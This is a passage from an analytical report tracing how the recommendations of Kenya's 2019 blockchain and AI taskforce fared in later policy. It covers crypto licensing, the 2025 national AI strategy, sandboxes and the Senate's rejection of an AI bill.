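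Peter Dole, whose company ran a blockchain land listing, had criticised the taskforce more sharply. Ogundeji reports that Dole found its approach too centralised and wanted "fluent disclosures of interests in whatever is recommended". Dole had a commercial interest of his own, but his call for disclosure was fair because the taskforce had taken so much of its evidence from industry.

### What happened to the main proposals

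A week before the handover, the central bank's governor, Patrick Njoroge, said that Kenya was "miles away" from accepting cryptocurrency as legal tender, according to CGTN Africa's *Task force report recommends use of cryptocurrency in Kenya*. In February 2022 the Central Bank of Kenya (2022) asked for public comments on a different idea, whether to issue a digital currency itself. Central banks in many countries were studying the question by then, so the consultation is not evidence that the taskforce had prompted it. The *Kenya CBDC Tracker* of the Human Rights Foundation, which is critical of such currencies, records 116 responses, generally in favour, though most respondents thought that central bank digital money was the same as crypto assets. In June 2023 the bank concluded that a digital currency "may not be a compelling priority in the short to medium term".

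In January 2020 Kenya's High Court ruled that the government could continue with Huduma Namba, its digital identity scheme, only with a proper legal framework for the data. In October 2021 the court quashed the rollout of Huduma cards because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. President William Ruto's government replaced the scheme with another digital identity, Maisha Namba, in 2023. Some of the taskforce's aims survived without its design, such as targeting subsidies to farmers, which an ordinary database can support. The Standard's opinion article *Kenya poised to build a robust digital ID ecosystem for inclusive growth* says that an agricultural information system helps the government to do this and has registered 6.9 million farmers.

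Kenya has held one general election since the report, in August 2022. The system described by the Carnegie Endowment (2022) used biometric voter registration, electronic voter identification and results transmission, but no blockchain. The electoral commission posted scanned result forms from polling stations on a public website, so newspapers and parties could add up the totals themselves. This provided much of the openness the taskforce had wanted from a ledger.

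Kenya moved slowly towards the taskforce's goal for payments. In a draft national strategy for 2025–2028, a system for instant transfers between banks, mobile wallets and microfinance institutions was still only a plan, CIO Africa reports. In 2026 the Treasury and the central bank drafted a payments bill that would make banks and M-Pesa open up their data, according to Techweez's *New Payment Bill Wants to Force Banks and M-PESA to Open Up* (2026). Like the gateway, both plans aim to connect rival services. But Kenyan banks had launched their own instant transfer service, PesaLink, in 2017, so the idea of linking providers predates the taskforce.

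The closest match in law is the Virtual Asset Service Providers Act of October 2025, which came into force on 4 November. The Act created a licensing system for crypto businesses, and regulations in 2026 set the operating rules for exchanges, wallet providers and issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep the same value as an ordinary currency (*Kenya's Stablecoin Rules Put East Africa's Digital Payments at a Crossroads*, 2026). One company, Supercoin, wants to introduce a stablecoin backed by Kenyan shillings (Capital FM, *Supercoin pushes to introduce Kenyan shilling-backed stablecoin*, 2026). A private company would issue this token, whereas the taskforce proposed central bank money.

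The taskforce had called for a legal framework for digital assets six years earlier, to help citizens and the state raise money. The Act mainly supervises private firms, and fear of financial crime probably did more to produce it than the taskforce's hopes for an infrastructure coin. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, expects countries to license or register crypto firms, and it put Kenya on its "grey list" for closer monitoring in February 2024. The abbreviations in the National Treasury's *Draft National Policy on VAs and VASPs* (2025), which preceded the Act, include those for the FATF, the police and the intelligence service, as well as ICOs.

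## Did Kenya's later AI policy take up the recommendations?

When Mucheru received the 2019 report, he promised that Kenyans could comment on it, that parliament would then discuss it, and that the government would fully support its recommendations. The ministry only partly kept the first promise. It put the report online, but Korir's account of the handover mentions no deadline or address for comments. By contrast, the ministry's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026), published in July 2026, set a closing date, gave two email addresses and supplied a form for proposing exact changes to the wording.

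There is no sign that parliament debated the report. The ministry's 2025 review of earlier AI policy describes the report but mentions no debate. A committee could still have discussed it without attracting notice.

Mucheru's promise of support was also less firm than it sounded. Techweez quoted him as saying of the recommendations, "We will definitely examine and support them," but reminded readers that they were only recommendations. The ministry made its clearest commitment on Twitter that day, when it backed a "Brain Trust" that would "give life to this report" and monitor future technologies, TokenPost reported. The ministry's 2025 list of AI stakeholders does not include such a body. The nearest equivalent came seven years after that commitment, when the Cabinet set up a standing committee to drive the national AI strategy and coordinate policy (Whitehead (2026), *Kenya's Cabinet forms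 AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*).

### The policies that followed

Kenyatta launched the Digital Economy Blueprint, a plan for digital government and business, in May 2019. It presented AI as a tool for entrepreneurs. The Blueprint came out two months before the handover of the taskforce's report, so it isn't evidence that the published report had any influence. However, the taskforce's findings had been ready since October 2018 and could have informed the Blueprint.

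The Data Protection Act followed in November 2019. It became the most important law for AI in Kenya, but it came from a separate data protection taskforce set up in 2018. The Act covers automated decisions, such as software rejecting a loan application without human involvement. In February 2026 the International Science Council (2026) reported that Kenya still had no dedicated AI law and relied on this Act instead.

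The National Digital Master Plan 2022–2032 was the next step towards an AI strategy. According to the ministry's later summary, it called for a strategy that would cover safety, ethics, access to data, technical standards, skills and the roles of national and county governments in investment. It also covered blockchain and quantum computing. This mix of subjects was close to the taskforce's, but the summary doesn't connect the plan to the 2019 report.

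Two other drafts came from outside the ministry. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya prepared a bill to regulate AI, which won little support from government, business or civil society. In April 2024 the Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice to help organisations develop and use AI responsibly. The code was still a draft when the ministry described it in March 2025.

That month the ICT ministry, by then renamed the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, launched the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). Work on it had begun in April 2024, nearly five years after the taskforce reported. The European Union and Germany paid for the document, and the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, ran the project.

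The taskforce had relied mainly on an open call for presentations. The ministry now held three workshops for people working in AI, who voted for a smaller working group. The project team also interviewed officials and donors, held town hall meetings around the country and ran an online survey, which drew answers from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties. The working group still included industry staff, from Safaricom and Microsoft, but it also included researchers, lawyers and the Bureau of Standards.

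### Where the strategy mentions the taskforce

The ministry mentioned the taskforce twice in the 2025 strategy. In Section 3.4.3, on Kenyan law, it listed the 2019 report among "previous policy efforts" and credited the taskforce with finding that the challenge in regulation was to support innovation and competition while protecting consumers, honest markets, financial stability and human life.

The strategy cites the taskforce, but the citation doesn't show much influence. The point describes a problem but offers no solution. Elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry makes nearly the same point without citing the taskforce, describing the balance between innovation and risk as a challenge for governments worldwide.

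The other mention is in a table of Kenya's strengths, where the ministry cites the creation of the taskforce as evidence of political will, but dates it to 2019 instead of 2018. There the ministry credits the government for appointing the group but doesn't use the group's advice. The main account of national politics, in section 3.3.3, names the Blueprint, the Master Plan and Konza City but omits the taskforce.

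CIPIT's article *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* makes a stronger claim, describing the 2019 report as the first in a series of documents that informed Kenya's AI priorities, followed by the Master Plan. Its writer, Florence Ogonjo, was on the strategy's working group and may have seen how its members used the report. But Ogonjo doesn't name a priority that came from it, and "first" may only mean earliest. The article is good evidence that people involved in the strategy knew of the 2019 report, but not that they adopted its proposals.

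None of the taskforce's 14 members appears in the strategy's lists of contributors. The lead consultant, Timothy Waema, came from the University of Nairobi, as Ndemo did, but a shared employer is not evidence of influence. Ndemo, who went on to become Kenya's ambassador to Belgium and the European Union, has no documented part in the strategy. The ministry did not name the people its team interviewed, so he or another member could have been among them.

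### Comparing the two documents

Two groups planning for AI in the same country will agree on many things, such as the need for faster internet and more trained people, without one copying the other. The table therefore separates the one idea that the ministry attributed to the taskforce from those that are only similar.

| Subject | 2019 report | 2025 strategy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of regulation | Balance innovation with protecting the public | Same aim, credited to the taskforce | Cited |
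| Infrastructure | More fibre-optic cable | Broadband, 5G, data centres and chip manufacturing | Similar without citation |
| Local data | Local research to reduce bias from foreign systems | Kenyan datasets and data labs | Similar without citation |
| Control of data | Government as main collector | Rules for sharing among many organisations | Absent |
| Skills | Public education about new technologies | School and university courses; public awareness campaign | Similar without citation |
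| Farming, health and education | Farm advice, better diagnosis, personalised lessons | Fertiliser advice, maternal health chatbot, tutoring systems | Similar without citation |
| Housing and manufacturing | Property valuation; prediction of machine failures | Not among the priority sectors | Absent |
| Financial fraud | Compulsory reports, checked by the central bank using AI | No such project | Absent |
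| Corruption | Blockchain and AI as the main remedy | No anti-corruption project | Absent |
| AI sandbox | Suspend laws that might block trials | Use trials to help write new rules | Similar without citation |
| Expert body | A national brain trust | No such body | Absent |

The ministry and private companies aim to lay more than 100,000 kilometres of fibre cable by 2027, which fits the taskforce's advice. But this is weak evidence that the taskforce influenced the plan, because the policy is older than the taskforce. The government had been investing in such networks for about 15 years when it launched the strategy. The plans for computing power go much further than the 2019 recommendations. CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan of the Kenyan National AI Strategy* lists a national semiconductor factory and three data centres capable of running AI, all within five years.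 In 2018, Mucheru had hoped for a semiconductor industry. A factory would be extremely ambitious for a country that reports unreliable electricity and water supplies.

People in the strategy's focus groups shared the taskforce's concern about systems trained abroad and asked for data that reflected African conditions. The ministry explained in more detail than the taskforce how to get this data. Government records are often on paper or held separately by each department, so the state would have to digitise them, check them for errors and put them in a common format before a data lab could offer them to researchers. The ministry also planned a legal framework for sharing data and tighter rules on storing it in Kenya.

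The plans for skills are also broader. The ministry wanted AI taught at every level of school, common AI courses in colleges and universities, and visas that favour foreign specialists. CIPIT also reports a project to train 100,000 public servants. The taskforce had worried about job losses in the civil service, and training may help some of those workers, though not people whose jobs disappear. Town hall participants asked the government to consider a welfare system for them, but the ministry did not include one among the strategy's projects.

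The strategy's safeguards for the public go well beyond those in the published accounts of the 2019 report. The ministry planned a compulsory ethical assessment of AI used in the public sector and a way for people to complain, perhaps through the national ombudsman. If a county bought software to decide which farmers received a subsidy, for example, officials would have to check for unfair results in advance, and a farmer whom the software wrongly rejected would have somewhere to appeal. However, the ministry planned to measure success by a fall in the number of reported incidents. This is a weak measure because a new complaints system should make that number rise at first, as more people learn where to report harm.

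The missing items matter most for judging uptake because they were the taskforce's more distinctive ideas. Many governments want AI to help farmers, but few would have independently proposed compulsory fraud reports that the central bank checks with AI. The 2025 strategy describes fraud detection mainly as something Kenyan banks and telecoms companies already do for themselves. The ministry still hoped AI would make public services more transparent and accountable, but it dropped the claim that blockchain and AI could defeat corruption. The strategy mentions blockchain only as one of several technologies that AI might support.

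Changes in government explain some of this. The taskforce designed its proposals to fit Kenyatta's Big Four Agenda, while the 2025 strategy follows Ruto's Bottom-Up Economic Transformation Agenda and Vision 2030, Kenya's long-term development plan. Healthcare and agriculture were priorities under both presidents. The strategy's other priority sectors include security, small businesses and the creative industries.

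The strategy also comes with a government funding commitment, unlike the AI proposals in the published accounts of the 2019 report. CIPIT puts the commitment at 152 billion shillings (about US$1.19 billion) by 2030, half of it for infrastructure. But the strategy sets few numerical targets, and many of its indicators, such as the number of AI start-ups or the share of women in AI, have none.

### AI sandboxes

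Of the taskforce's recommendations, the sandbox seems the most likely to have carried over into later policy, but the ministry had a more recent source for the idea. Several people interviewed for the 2025 strategy said Kenya needed platforms for testing AI, according to the ministry's summary. The sandbox's purpose had also changed, from suspending laws that might block experiments to finding out what rules AI needed.

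Kenya already had a sandbox open to some AI products. The Communications Authority, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, started it in 2023, with trials lasting six to twelve months. *Kenya's ICT Sandbox*, by the Datasphere Initiative, records only three applications. The authority had accepted one and was considering the other two. According to Dawan Africa, it invited more applications, including for AI, by 30 July 2026. But the invitation covered AI in information and communications, so a hospital's diagnostic system or a bank's credit model might not qualify.

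This gap helps to explain why people were still asking for an AI sandbox in April 2026, when officials and business representatives at a meeting in Nairobi proposed one lasting 90 days. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said it would let the government learn about AI without stifling a young industry, according to *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox in bid to lead Africa's digital future* (Kamau, 2026). Thigo's office organised the meeting with the state investment agency and the American Chamber of Commerce in Kenya. Kamau's report doesn't mention the taskforce, which had recommended an AI sandbox almost seven years earlier.

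In ninety days, a regulator could give a lender's software thousands of old applications and check whether it rejected women more often than men with similar incomes. Ninety days is too short to find out whether borrowers repay one-year loans, or whether a diagnostic system improves patients' health over time. A short sandbox would therefore suit early checks, with longer monitoring after a product goes on sale.

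### The draft policy and the failed bill

By January 2026 the ministry had started writing a national policy on AI and emerging technologies (Techweez, *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*, 2026). It launched a national dialogue on 9 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry *Kenya*, and asked for comments on a full draft by 4 August. Besides AI, the draft covers blockchain, robotics, virtual and augmented reality, and quantum computing. According to the business news site Khusoko, a technology must meet at least two of four tests to qualify: it changes quickly, it could combine with other technologies, existing law doesn't fully cover it, or it carries unresolved risks.

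The draft brings AI and blockchain together again, as Mucheru did in 2018. But it has a clearer and more recent origin in the 2025 strategy, which called for a policy on "AI and emerging technologies". The strategy also proposed a review of existing laws, including employment, intellectual property and cybercrime laws. Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at Bowmans Kenya, note that the draft has a roadmap for reforming existing laws. The ministry's public notice doesn't mention the taskforce.

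Parliament had meanwhile received a more ambitious proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu. According to EY (2026), it would have placed heavier duties on high-risk AI systems and created an independent commissioner. The commissioner would have registered and audited AI systems and investigated complaints. A separate authority would have set standards and run sandboxes for start-ups, with an advisory committee to warn the government about new risks. This committee would have done part of the job the taskforce had intended for its brain trust.

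The Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill in October, as Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. The bill's penalties included fines of up to 5 million shillings or a share of annual turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as harmful deepfakes. The committee feared that these penalties and the bill's strict compliance duties would drive small local developers out of the market. Ngugi thought the concern reasonable because most Kenyan AI companies are start-ups without legal departments, but pointed out that rejecting the bill left the gap in the law open.

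By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that Kenya settle its national policy before passing an AI law (Whitehead (2026), *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The ministry had set out the same order in 2025, with a policy and light regulation first and an Act once AI had matured in Kenya. The committee's worry about small developers also resembles the taskforce's argument for balanced regulation, but the reports of its decision don't link the two.
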